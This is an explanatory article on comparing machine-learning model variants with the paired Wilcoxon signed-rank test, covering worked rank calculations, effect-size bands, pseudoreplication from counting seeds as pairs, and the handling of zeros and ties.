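# Comparing machine-learning model variants across datasets with paired Wilcoxon tests and effect-size bands

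## The question the test answers and the terms it uses

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a statistical test for paired measurements. Machine-learning researchers use it to compare two versions of a model. They score both versions on the same datasets, subtract one score from the other on each dataset, and check whether the differences are shifted in one direction more than chance would explain. Many also report an effect size, which measures how large the difference is, and label it with a word such as "small" or "large".

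### Two variants on fourteen datasets

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) illustrates the test with a comparison small enough to follow by hand. The comparison uses C4.5, Ross Quinlan's program for learning decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of questions to a case (is the patient over fifty? does the scan show a lump?) until the case reaches a leaf, which gives a prediction. The setting m is the minimum number of training examples in a leaf. When m is zero, the program may keep splitting until a leaf fits a single odd example, and such a tree tends to learn the quirks of its training data. A larger m produces a coarser tree.

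Versions of a learner that differ in this way are called variants. Variant A, the old one, kept m at zero. Variant B, the new one, used cross-validation to choose m for each dataset from nine values between 0 and 50. It trained a tree with each value on four fifths of the training examples, scored it on the remaining fifth, repeated this until every fifth had been used once for scoring, and kept the m that scored best. Both variants ran on 14 two-class datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection.

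The score is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. A classifier gives each case a number, with a higher number meaning the case is more likely to be positive, and the user picks a threshold above which cases are labelled positive. The ROC curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of positive cases labelled correctly against the share of negative cases wrongly labelled positive. The AUC equals the probability that a random positive case gets a higher number than a random negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, so *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026), a study of language models on tabular data, uses 0.5 as the baseline a model has to beat.

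The table shows both scores and the paired difference, B's score minus A's on the same dataset. A positive difference favours B. The rows run from B's largest gain to its largest loss.

| Dataset | A (m = 0) | B (m tuned) | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | +0.063 |
| rheum | 0.619 | 0.666 | +0.047 |
| cmc | 0.628 | 0.661 | +0.033 |
| primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | +0.022 |
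| wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | +0.021 |
| breast cancer wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | +0.017 |
| voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | +0.009 |
| liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | +0.007 |
| ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | +0.006 |
| adult (sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | +0.005 |
| lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.000 |
| mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | −0.005 |
| breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | −0.008 |

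B leads on ten datasets, trails on two and ties on two. Anyone deciding whether to tune m would want to know whether B would also lead on similar datasets or whether these 14 happened to suit it. The signed-rank test helps answer that question. They would also want to know whether the lead is large enough to justify the tuning, which takes 45 extra training runs per dataset (nine settings times five folds), and an effect size helps them judge that.

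Statistical significance and effect size can lead to different conclusions. A gain of 0.001 that appears on nearly all of 500 datasets is almost certainly real but hardly worth pursuing. A gain of 0.1 on each of three datasets would matter a great deal if it held up, but when two variants are equally good, one of them beats the other on all three datasets a quarter of the time.

### From a null hypothesis to a p-value

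A test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption of no difference. For the signed-rank test, the assumption is that the paired differences are symmetric about zero, so a gain of 0.02 for B is as likely as a loss of 0.02. Symmetry is a stronger assumption than it looks, and Urbano (2026) bases his argument against the test on it in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

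A cruder calculation than Wilcoxon's illustrates this. It leaves out the two ties and ignores the sizes of the other twelve differences. Under the null hypothesis, A and B are equally likely to win each of the twelve comparisons, which gives 4,096 equally likely outcomes. B wins ten or more comparisons in 79 of them. A wins ten or more in another 79, which would have been just as striking, so the p-value is 158 divided by 4,096, or 0.039. The signed-rank test improves on this count by ranking the differences by absolute size, so that B's win of 0.063 counts for more than its loss of 0.005.

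The p-value of 0.039 measures how improbable the observed result would be if the null hypothesis were correct. Demšar warns against mistaking it for the probability of the null hypothesis, which here would mean a 3.9 percent chance that the variants are equally good.

By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 0.05. A Type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and so reporting a difference that does not exist. The Type I error rate is how often a test produces this error when the null hypothesis is true. With a threshold of 0.05, a test that works as intended keeps that rate at 5 percent or lower. A Type II error is missing a difference that exists, and power is the probability that a test detects such a difference.

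It is easy to overestimate power with so few datasets. In the coin calculation, B needs at least ten wins out of twelve to get a p-value below 0.05, since nine wins give 0.146. If B really beats A on three datasets in every four, it will reach ten wins out of twelve only 39 percent of the time, and a researcher would report no significant difference the other 61 percent. More datasets raise the power. A test that uses the sizes of the differences usually does too, which is the main reason to prefer the signed-rank test to a count of wins. On the 14 datasets above, the signed-rank test also rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

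Neither p-value shows how much better B is. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper on claims to the state of the art in AI, points out that significance alone confounds the size of an effect with the size of the sample. Given enough datasets, almost any consistent difference becomes significant. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, a 2026 study of how people label sentences, likewise treats a small p-value as a sign that one group tends to score higher, and uses the effect size to judge how much higher.

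### Putting a number on the size

The simplest effect size here is the mean of the paired differences. They sum to 0.217 across 14 datasets, so the mean is 0.0155. The median, or middle value, is 0.008, halfway between the seventh and eighth differences when sorted.

The mean gain is nearly twice the median because lymphography, rheum and cmc together supply two thirds of the total gain, while most of the remaining differences are close to zero. A distribution like this is skewed, meaning it has a longer tail on one side. A value far from the rest is an outlier, and outliers affect the mean much more than the median. If B had gained 0.163 on lymphography instead of 0.063, the mean would have risen to 0.0226 and the median would have stayed at 0.008.

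The mean and median differences are in units of AUC, so a reader needs to be familiar with AUC to judge them. Other effect sizes have no units and run from −1 to +1. For every model, *Do You Even Need More Data?* reports the median paired difference and a unitless effect size, the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation, which compares the ranks of the differences that favor B with the ranks of those that favor A.

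An effect-size band is a range of effect sizes that share a label. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* uses Cliff's delta, the probability that a random item from one group exceeds a random item from another minus the probability of the reverse, and sets thresholds of 0.147 for negligible, 0.33 for small and 0.474 for medium. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), on language models that grade text, uses a different effect size, r, and treats 0.1 as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large, following the psychologist Jacob Cohen's 1988 conventions. Those conventions do not refer to AUC, datasets or the effort of tuning m.

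### Why pairing helps

The datasets vary in difficulty, so scores differ far more across datasets than between A and B. A's scores range from 0.583 on lung cancer, not much better than guessing, to 1.000 on mushroom. The largest gap between A and B on any dataset is 0.063. The standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from their average, is 0.160 for A's scores and 0.020 for the paired differences.

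If the dataset names were lost, we would have only 14 scores for A, averaging 0.805, and 14 for B, averaging 0.820. The standard error of the gap between these averages is how much the gap would typically vary if we drew another 14 datasets for each model. For two unrelated sets of scores, it is about 0.060, four times the gap of 0.015, so no sensible test could detect a difference. When the scores are paired by dataset, the standard error of the mean difference drops to about 0.0054, roughly a third of the gap.

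Both calculations use the same 28 scores, but subtracting the paired scores removes any effect a dataset has on both variants alike. Mushroom is easy for both A and B, so its easiness cancels. Urbano describes the same effect in information retrieval, the study of search systems, where researchers score two systems on the same search topics and some topics are much harder than others. Pairing doesn't help if the variants share no such difficulty, but on benchmark datasets they usually do.

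### How the test reached machine learning

Frank Wilcoxon was a chemist who, according to Bradley's *Wilcoxon, Frank*, learned statistics in the mid-1920s in a study group that worked through a new book by the statistician R. A. Fisher. Wilcoxon's *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* (1945, reprinted 1992) distinguishes experiments with unpaired replications from experiments with paired comparisons, which yield a series of positive and negative differences. It proposes a rank test for each design, and the signed-rank test is the one for pairs.

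To save labour, Wilcoxon wanted "a rapid approximate idea of the significance" of a difference, as quoted in Significance's *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non-parametric path*. The standard tool, the t-test, divides the average difference by its standard error. Working out a standard error by hand means squaring every deviation and taking a root, while ranks need only sorting and adding. Berry, Mielke and Johnston (2012), in *The Two-sample Rank-sum Test*, note that Wilcoxon printed a table of exact probabilities for the smaller rank sum, so an experimenter could look up the answer. They also recall that statisticians of the 1930s and 1940s already distrusted the t-test on data with outliers, which gave them another reason to use rank methods.

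The paper was a little over three pages long and, as van Zwet (2012) remarks in *Erich Lehmann on rank methods*, led to research that would fill thousands of pages. The psychologist Sidney Siegel brought the signed-rank test to a much wider audience with his 1956 textbook *Nonparametric Statistics for the Behavioral Sciences*.

Machine learning was late to adopt overall comparisons across datasets. Demšar reviewed the 491 papers in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) from 1999 to 2003 and found 174 that compared at least two classifiers by a performance score. The share of these that made any such overall comparison was 53 percent in 1999, 44 percent in both 2000 and 2001, 26 percent in 2002 and 45 percent in 2003, or about 73 papers in total. The others gave only a table of results or an informal remark about it.

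The 73 or so papers that went further used a few techniques. Nearly all significance tests were t-tests, which compared two methods, one method with all its rivals, or every possible pair. Each of these three uses appeared in 3 to 16 percent of a given year's papers. Between 4 and 16 percent counted the datasets on which one method won by a significant margin, up to 9 percent counted plain wins, and up to 10 percent averaged the scores over datasets. The survey's table has no row for the signed-rank test. Demšar cautions that some papers did not describe their methods clearly enough to classify with confidence.

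He objected to all of these practices except the plain count of wins, which he thought safe but weak. An average lets a very good result on one dataset make up for mediocre results on the rest. The t-test treats a gain of 0.02 as the same on an easy dataset as on a hard one, assumes roughly normal differences when there are fewer than about 30 datasets, and is sensitive to outliers. Counting only significant wins can miss a consistent advantage. If one algorithm beats another on each of a thousand datasets, but never by a significant margin, the count is zero, even though a thousand straight wins could not plausibly be luck. To compare two classifiers over several datasets, he recommended the signed-rank test.

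The t-test remains more common than Wilcoxon's signed-rank test in some fields. Urbano cites surveys of information-retrieval conferences in which about 65 percent of papers use the t-test and 25 percent use Wilcoxon's. Researchers still use Wilcoxon's test widely, including in studies of language models. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies it to ratings of answers to the same 585 questions, and *Beyond IID* (2026) runs it on all 351 pairings of 27 methods for tabular data, over 142 datasets.

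## Deciding what counts as one pair

The comparison of the two C4.5 variants has 14 pairs, one for each dataset. Training both variants ten times on every dataset would give 140 pairs, and comparing their predictions case by case would give many more. The signed-rank test can be computed from any list of paired differences. It assumes that the differences are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help predict another, but no step of the calculation checks this. The researcher has to decide what counts as one pair (the unit of analysis), and that decision can change the p-value by several orders of magnitude.

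### Datasets, test items and runs

When datasets are the units, the 14 datasets represent all the datasets on which someone might use C4.5. A small p-value then supports a claim about other datasets of the same kind. Most researchers who propose a learning method want to make this claim.

When test items are the units, the dataset stays fixed and each patient, question or programming task supplies one pair. The claim is then about new items from the same source, which suits a study of one benchmark. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compares versions of a coding agent, a language model that carries out software tasks. Each version attempts every task three times. The study averages the three attempts and runs the signed-rank test over tasks, because "the unit of inference is the task, not the seed". Pooling the attempts would have mixed differences in difficulty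 between tasks with variation between attempts at the same task.

Repeated runs are the third candidate. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and changing it changes things like a network's initial weights. If each seed gives one pair, a small p-value indicates that B would probably beat A again if the same people retrained both on the same data. How broadly this conclusion applies depends on what the seed controls. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), each new seed also redraws the data and the training and test splits, so the variation across seeds reflects more than differences in initial weights.

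Money-Kyrle, Dablander and colleagues (2026), in *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints*, use runs as units to compare models that predict properties of drug-like molecules. For each property, they repeated five-fold cross-validation 200 times, used one repeat for tuning, and treated each of the other 199 as a pair. They expected even small differences to be significant with so many repeats, so they relied mainly on effect sizes. That was sensible, because researchers can add repeats by using more computing time, and if one model is better than another by any amount on those molecules, enough repeats will make the p-value arbitrarily small. To check whether one method ranked higher across 12 toxicity tasks, they instead counted each task once.

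When the paired units are test items, the trained models stay fixed, so the result applies only to those models. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-improvement methods for AI models, scored three seeds of each method on the same 175 problems. With a method based on majority voting, the first seed's model learned to solve 20 problems it had failed before and lost 11 it had solved. The second gained 19 and lost 29, and the third gained 18 and lost 24. A test over the 175 problems for the first seed alone would have missed that the method looked harmful on the other two. The study reports the spread across seeds but no pooled p-value, because it had only three seeds.

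The same choice arises with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. *Scientific Agents* (2026) distinguishes three versions for benchmarks whose questions fall into groups: resampling whole groups, resampling questions within fixed groups, and ignoring the groups and resampling questions from the whole benchmark. Only the first allows for the possibility that new kinds of question would give a different result, but the paper warns that it is unstable with fewer than eight groups.

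### Why extra seeds do not enlarge the sample

For comparisons over several datasets, Demšar states that the sample size is the number of datasets, not the number of test cases in each dataset or the number of training runs. Repeated runs serve only to make each dataset's score reliable. He asks researchers to do enough runs for that and, preferably, to evaluate both variants on the same random splits. They then average the runs and enter one difference per dataset into the test.

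Demšar's reason is that runs on the same dataset use overlapping training data. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples, so their results are correlated. Some tests accept several observations per dataset, but only if those observations are independent, and he knew of none that could allow for the overlap. Averaging the runs avoids the problem but discards how much they vary, so a dataset on which ten runs agree closely counts the same as one on which they differ widely.

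An invented example shows the effect of counting each run, instead of each dataset, as a pair. Suppose B's differences on five datasets are +0.010, −0.015, +0.020, +0.030 and +0.040. Ranked by absolute size, the one loss has rank 2 and the four gains have ranks 1, 3, 4 and 5, so the rank sums are 2 and 13. Under the null hypothesis, each rank is equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 32 equally likely patterns. The negative ranks sum to 2 or less in three of them. Doubling that count to include the other direction gives a p-value of 6/32, or about 0.19.

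Now suppose the researcher repeats everything with ten seeds, giving 50 pairs, and the results barely change. The ten losses take ranks 11 to 20, which sum to 155, against 1,120 for the gains, and the usual normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.000003. The study still has only five datasets, and B still loses on one of them. The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation rises only from 0.73 to 0.76, because it measures the imbalance between the rank sums, not the number of ranks.

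The variance of the mean difference explains why the seeds add so little. With N datasets and K runs on each, it is

σ_D² / N + σ_R² / (N × K)

where σ_D is the standard deviation of the true difference from dataset to dataset and σ_R is the standard deviation from run to run. Extra runs shrink only the second term. The five differences above have a standard deviation of 0.021. If runs on one dataset vary by 0.010, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.0104 with one run per dataset, 0.0095 with ten and 0.0094 with a million. Twenty datasets with a single run each would bring it down to 0.0052, for less than half the computing that ten seeds on five datasets require.

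*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) applies a fuller version of this to reinforcement-learning agents trained on a set of maps. It separates variation due to the training seed, the map, the combination of the two, and the noise from rescoring the same agent on the same map. Extra seeds cannot reduce the variation that comes from using only a few maps.

The mistake is a form of pseudoreplication, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines as "counting non-independent observations as if they were independent". Its example is a network simulation that records a million data packets in one run. The packets share a layout, a seed and radio conditions, so the run counts as one observation.

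In *Minimal Superior Penalties*, Ahmadian (2026) studied a score that decides which version of a classifier to keep, and varied the penalty it adds for wrong predictions. In the experiments with ten classes, the selected classifiers did better on average as the penalty grew. But runs with different seeds and selection settings were nested within the same experimental cells, and once he allowed for the nesting, he could not distinguish the improvement from noise. He therefore presents it as a description of his data, not a confirmed effect.

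### How recent papers have counted

*Do You Even Need More Data?* follows Demšar's rule. To test whether a language model does better than guessing on tabular data, it averages up to five runs on each of 24 datasets, subtracts 0.5 from each average AUC and runs the signed-rank test on the 24 results. Counting each dataset once is right, but the paper also replaces any AUC below 0.5 with one minus that AUC, which may undermine the test. If the paper did this to the scores in the test, no difference could be negative, and a model that guessed at random would easily pass.

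Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues (2026), in *MarathonTS*, compare 30 ways of generating long artificial time series on nine datasets, with ten seeds each. Seeds on one dataset aren't independent, so their tests across datasets use one mean over seeds per dataset. This leaves nine units and only modest statistical power. The methods differed as a group, but the planned comparisons between specific approaches were inconclusive under a rule that also required a difference of practical size.

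Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, pools results from five datasets, two kinds of model and ten seeds, counting each of the 100 combinations as one pair. The study tests whether rebalancing the classes makes a classifier's predicted probabilities less trustworthy when one class is rare. SMOTE, a rebalancing method that generates artificial examples of the rare class, raises the calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) from 0.052 to 0.061 on average (p < 0.001).

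Liu also reports the averages for each dataset, so a reader can redo the test with datasets as units. The error rises on all five, by between 0.002 and 0.015. An increase on every dataset is the strongest result that five datasets can produce, and its two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Random undersampling, which discards examples of the common class, raises the error by between 0.043 and 0.387 and gets the same p-value. The five increases make the harm from undersampling hard to doubt, but the p-value below 0.001 is less trustworthy because it comes from counting each dataset 20 times.

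This floor on the p-value affects many studies. If B wins on all N datasets, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/2^N, so the lowest possible value is 0.031 with six datasets and 0.125 with four. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) uses four datasets and five seeds, so a signed-rank test across its datasets could never reach 0.05. It does avoid double counting within each dataset by cutting each series into non-overlapping windows for scoring.

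Overlap can also come from the way researchers build their samples. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, look for small subsets of a benchmark that predict an agent's score on the full benchmark. To compare ways of choosing a subset, they drew 1,000 artificial test suites of 250 tasks from one pool of 500, and each suite supplied a pair. Two suites share about 125 tasks on average. When they searched for suites that overlapped less than that, they could keep only three of the 1,000.

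They acknowledge that this makes their p-values optimistic. The suites come in nine levels of difficulty, so as a check they treated each level as one unit and counted wins. One of their methods beat the strongest baseline on all nine levels (p = 0.004), whether it chose 5 or 10 percent of the tasks. Another won on all nine at 5 percent and on eight of nine at 10 percent (p = 0.039). The nine levels draw on the same 500 tasks, so they aren't fully independent, but nine is a much more realistic count of independent pairs than 1,000.

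### Testing inside each dataset and combining the results

Some researchers test each dataset separately, with its items as the units, and then count the datasets on which B wins significantly. They argue that some wins are luck and shouldn't count. Demšar replies that a test cannot distinguish lucky wins from real ones. The count depends on an arbitrary threshold of 0.05, so it is zero in his example of a model that wins on all thousand datasets but never significantly.

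The count can also be too high. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* that if two systems are equally good on 100 independent datasets, tests at the 0.05 level will find about five significant differences, and the chance of finding at least one is 99.4 percent.

They propose a way to count the datasets on which B is better while limiting the chance of overcounting. To test whether B is better on at least u of N datasets, the method sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and checks whether the rest still give evidence that B is better on at least one dataset. The Bonferroni version multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number remaining. The Fisher version combines the remaining p-values by adding their logarithms, so several p-values just above the threshold can together give strong evidence. The count is the largest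 u that passes at 0.05, provided every smaller u also passes.

Their comparison of two English parsers, Mate and Redshift, shows how much the number of genres with a significant difference can depend on the method. The p-values on seven genres of text were 0.0046, 0.0376 and five values between 0.08 and 0.17. Without correction, two genres are significant at the 0.05 level. The count is one with Bonferroni, because 7 × 0.0046 is 0.03 but 6 × 0.0376 is 0.23, and five with Fisher. Mate scored higher on all seven genres, so a signed-rank test with genres as units gives a p-value of 2/128, or 0.016.

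Fisher's version is valid only when the datasets are independent. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with no real differences, and Fisher's version wrongly found at least one difference in 2 percent of the simulations. When they made two thirds of the datasets correlated, its error rate rose to 23 percent, while Bonferroni's stayed just under 5 percent.

Tests within datasets and a test across datasets measure different things. For example, the same paper compares two part-of-speech taggers, MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, on 23 languages. The difference is significant on 11 languages, and Fisher's method raises the count to 16. But MIMICK is ahead on only four of the 11 and CHAR→TAG on the other seven, so the 16 is a count of languages on which the taggers differ. Counting wins for one tagger would require p-values that are small only when that tagger is ahead.

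A signed-rank test on the 23 differences gives rank sums of 141.5 for MIMICK and 134.5 for CHAR→TAG, with a p-value of about 0.92. There is no sign that either program is better across languages in general, although there is very strong evidence that MIMICK is better on Chinese and CHAR→TAG on Basque. The signed-rank test checks whether the differences tend to favor one system across the whole collection. Dror and colleagues describe Demšar's tests as checking whether the two systems differ on at least one dataset, but this example suggests otherwise, since the p-value is high even though the systems clearly differ on several datasets.

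Choosing a default tagger for an untested language requires the test across languages, but someone choosing a tagger for Basque should look at the Basque result.

### Where the datasets come from

A test across datasets treats them as a random sample from some larger population, but they almost never are. Researchers choose datasets because they are public, appeared in earlier papers or fit on their machines, so it is often hard to describe the population more precisely than "datasets like these".

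Datasets can also depend on one another. Dror and colleagues call two datasets independent if they share no examples and neither is a transformation of the other. Some common collections fail even this modest standard. For example, one collection they use has 12 tests of whether a program can judge the tone of product reviews, all made by pairing just four product categories in different ways as training and test data.

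What counts as one dataset can also be arbitrary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure, and notes that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. The signed-rank test has the same weakness. The five invented datasets gave a p-value of 0.19. Splitting the dataset with a gain of 0.040 into halves with gains of 0.039 and 0.041 lowers the p-value to 0.094. Also splitting the dataset with a gain of 0.030 in the same way lowers it to 0.047, which is significant at the 0.05 level, even though no new examples were added.

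Forecasting benchmarks can include related datasets. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) lists 14 sets of series from eight sources. Three are the monthly, quarterly and yearly parts of one forecasting competition, and another three are the same parts of its successor. A cautious analyst could average the differences within each source before running the test, as one would average over seeds. This reduces the test's power and requires the differences to be on comparable scales.

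Roque and colleagues mainly studied dataset selection. They ranked 13 forecasting models on every possible subset of their datasets and counted how many models could come first on at least one subset. With four datasets, which they describe as typical of published studies, 46 percent of the models could come first and 77 percent could reach the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54 and 92 percent. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 percent, but 77 percent of the models could still reach the top three. They also count a careless or random choice of a few datasets as cherry-picking, because it can mislead in the same way as a deliberate one.

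A p-value doesn't protect against choosing datasets after seeing the results. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately silly method that drops the first quarter of every time series and measures the distance between what is left. The method beats the ordinary distance on all 20 datasets picked from the archive, which would give the signed-rank test a p-value of about 0.000002. On the whole archive, the advantage disappears. The p-value is valid only if nobody looked at the results before choosing the datasets, and an outside reader usually can't tell whether that is true. A list of datasets fixed before the first run, with a result reported for each, gives the reader something to check.

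## Running the signed-rank test step by step

Once there is one difference per dataset, the rest of the test is sorting, adding and looking up a probability. The steps for N paired differences are as follows.

1. Subtract A's score from B's on every dataset.
2. Ignore the signs and rank the differences by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to N for the largest. Differences of equal size share the average of the ranks they occupy.
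3. Add up the ranks of the datasets on which B won. This sum is R+. The ranks of the datasets on which B lost add up to R−.
4. Take the smaller of the two sums, T.
5. Find the probability of a T this small or smaller if the null hypothesis is true. That is the two-sided p-value.

The two sums always add up to N(N+1)/2, which is a useful check on hand calculations. If A and B are equally good, each sum should be about half of that total. A small T means one variant has nearly all the high ranks.

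### Counting sign patterns

Under the null hypothesis, the differences are symmetric about zero, so every pattern of signs on the ranks is equally likely. The p-value is the fraction of patterns that give a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. With three datasets, the ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and there are eight ways to assign signs to them.

| Ranks with a minus sign | R− | R+ |
|---|---|---|
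| none | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 0 |

If B wins on all three datasets, T is 0. Two of the eight patterns give a T of 0, one where B wins on every dataset and one where A does, so the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. If B loses only on the dataset with the smallest difference, T is 1. Four patterns give a T of 1 or less, so the p-value is 4/8, or 0.5.

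A fourth dataset adds rank 4 and doubles the number of patterns to 16. In half of them rank 4 has a plus sign and R− stays as it was, and in the other half R− grows by 4. The number of patterns that give each value of R− from 0 to 10 is therefore 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1. In general, if c(N, t) is the number of patterns of N ranks in which R− equals t,

c(N, t) = c(N − 1, t) + c(N − 1, t − N)

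A computer can quickly build the whole distribution this way, without listing the sign patterns. The count uses only the ranks, and any 14 differences without ties or zeros have the ranks 1 to 14, so one table works for every such experiment.

For larger N, the distribution of R− is close to a normal curve, whose mean and variance are easy to derive. Rank k contributes either k or 0 to R−, each with probability one half, so it adds k/2 to the mean and k²/4 to the variance. Summing over all the ranks gives

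mean = N(N+1)/4

variance = N(N+1)(2N+1)/24

The test then computes z = (T − mean) / √variance and rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level when z is below −1.96. The normal approximation is good near the middle of the distribution and poor in the tails. When B wins on all 14 datasets, the exact p-value is 0.00012, but the approximation gives 0.00098, eight times as much.

### The fourteen datasets in full

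Here are the 14 differences from the C4.5 comparison again, now sorted by absolute size and ranked.

| Dataset | B − A | Rank | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| lung cancer | 0.000 | 1.5 | half to each |
| mushroom | 0.000 | 1.5 | half to each |
| adult (sample) | +0.005 | 3.5 | R+ |
| iris | −0.005 | 3.5 | R− |
| ionosphere | +0.006 | 5 | R+ |
| liver disorders | +0.007 | 6 | R+ |
| breast cancer | −0.008 | 7 | R− |
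| voting | +0.009 | 8 | R+ |
| breast cancer wisconsin | +0.017 | 9 | R+ |
| wine | +0.021 | 10 | R+ |
| primary tumor | +0.022 | 11 | R+ |
| cmc | +0.033 | 12 | R+ |
| rheum | +0.047 | 13 | R+ |
| lymphography | +0.063 | 14 | R+ |

The differences for adult and iris are the same size, so each gets rank 3.5, the average of ranks 3 and 4. The two zero differences take ranks 1 and 2, and Demšar splits their total evenly between R+ and R−. This gives R+ = 93 and R− = 12, which add up to 105, the correct total for 14 datasets.

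T is 12, which is below the tabulated critical value of 21 for 14 datasets at the 0.05 level, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. The critical value is 21 because 405 of the 16,384 sign patterns have an R− of 21 or less, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.049, and at 22 the p-value exceeds 0.05. For a T of 12, 70 patterns have an R− of 12 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 70/16,384, or 0.0085.

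The normal approximation leads to the same conclusion. The mean is 52.5, the variance is 253.75 and z is −40.5/15.93, or −2.54, which gives a p-value of 0.011.

B's two losses, on iris and breast cancer, are small. If B had lost on lymphography and rheum instead, with every difference keeping its size, R− would have been 28.5 and the test would not have rejected the null hypothesis. B would still have won ten datasets and lost two, but its average gain would have shrunk from 0.0155 to 0.0016.

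### How many datasets the test needs

For several numbers of datasets, the next table gives the p-value of a clean sweep, 2/2^N, and the largest T with a p-value below 0.05.

| Datasets | Smallest two-sided p | Largest T with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | none |
| 5 | 0.0625 | none |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 8 |
| 14 | 0.00012 | 21 |

A two-sided test on five datasets can therefore never reach significance at the 0.05 level, whatever the results. With six datasets, the test can show that B is better only if B wins on all of them. If B really is better on nine datasets in ten, it will win all six only 53 percent of the time. With seven datasets, B can lose on one, provided that difference is the smallest or second smallest in absolute value.

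A one-sided test of whether B is better halves these p-values, so B winning on all five datasets gives 0.031. This is legitimate if the researcher chose the direction before seeing any results and would have reported A winning on all five as no evidence of a difference. Readers can rarely verify both conditions when a new method is compared with an old one.

### Zeros

The sign patterns require each difference to have a sign and its own rank. A difference of exactly zero has no sign, and there are three common ways to handle it.

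Wilcoxon later advised dropping the zero differences and testing the rest. Demšar keeps them and splits their ranks evenly between R+ and R−, ignoring one if their number is odd. His reason, given in his discussion of win counts, is that a tie supports the null hypothesis and so should not be thrown away. In 1959, the statistician John Pratt proposed a compromise that includes the zeros in the ranking, so that the other differences get higher ranks, but leaves the zeros' ranks out of both sums.

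Pratt's objection to dropping zeros was that it can reward a variant for doing worse. His example has 13 differences:

0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17, −18

Suppose the differences are B's gains in thousandths of AUC. With the zero dropped, the only loss has rank 12 of 12, so R− is 12, and the one-sided p-value in favour of B is 70/4,096, or 0.0171. If every difference were 0.5 lower, the zero would become a loss of 0.5 with rank 1, and the large loss would move up to rank 13 of 13. R− would then be 14, and the p-value would fall to 109/8,192, or 0.0133, so the evidence for B would get stronger even though B did worse on every dataset. With Pratt's method, the p-value rises from 0.0120 to 0.0133 when B gets worse, as expected.

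The choice makes little difference for the 14 datasets. The exact p-values below come from counting sign patterns over the observed ranks, including ties, with signs assigned only to the 12 nonzero differences.

| Treatment of the two zeros | T | Exact p | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 6.5 | 0.0073 | 0.011 |
| Split between the sums | 12 | 0.0078 | 0.011 |
| Ranked, then left out (Pratt) | 10.5 | 0.0078 | 0.011 |

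How zeros are handled matters a great deal when most pairs tie, which is normal when the units are test items that a model either passes or fails. Suppose A and B get the same result on 94 of 100 questions and B wins the other six. Dropping the zeros leaves six wins and no losses, with an exact p-value of 0.031, and Pratt's method gives the same. Splitting the ranks of the 94 zeros and using the ordinary formula for z gives a p-value of 0.31. The formula treats the zeros as if their signs could have come out either way, which inflates the variance and shrinks z.

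I'd therefore not split zeros in a sample like this.

 

### Ties and rounded scores

Nonzero differences of equal absolute value get average ranks, as those for adult and iris did. This changes the set of possible rank sums, so the printed tables no longer apply exactly. Average ranks can also give a smaller p-value than any way of breaking the ties. In another of Pratt's examples, the differences are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and −4. The one-sided p-value is 14/128, or 0.109, with average ranks. Breaking the ties in any way, for example by measuring more precisely, raises it to 19/128, or 0.148.

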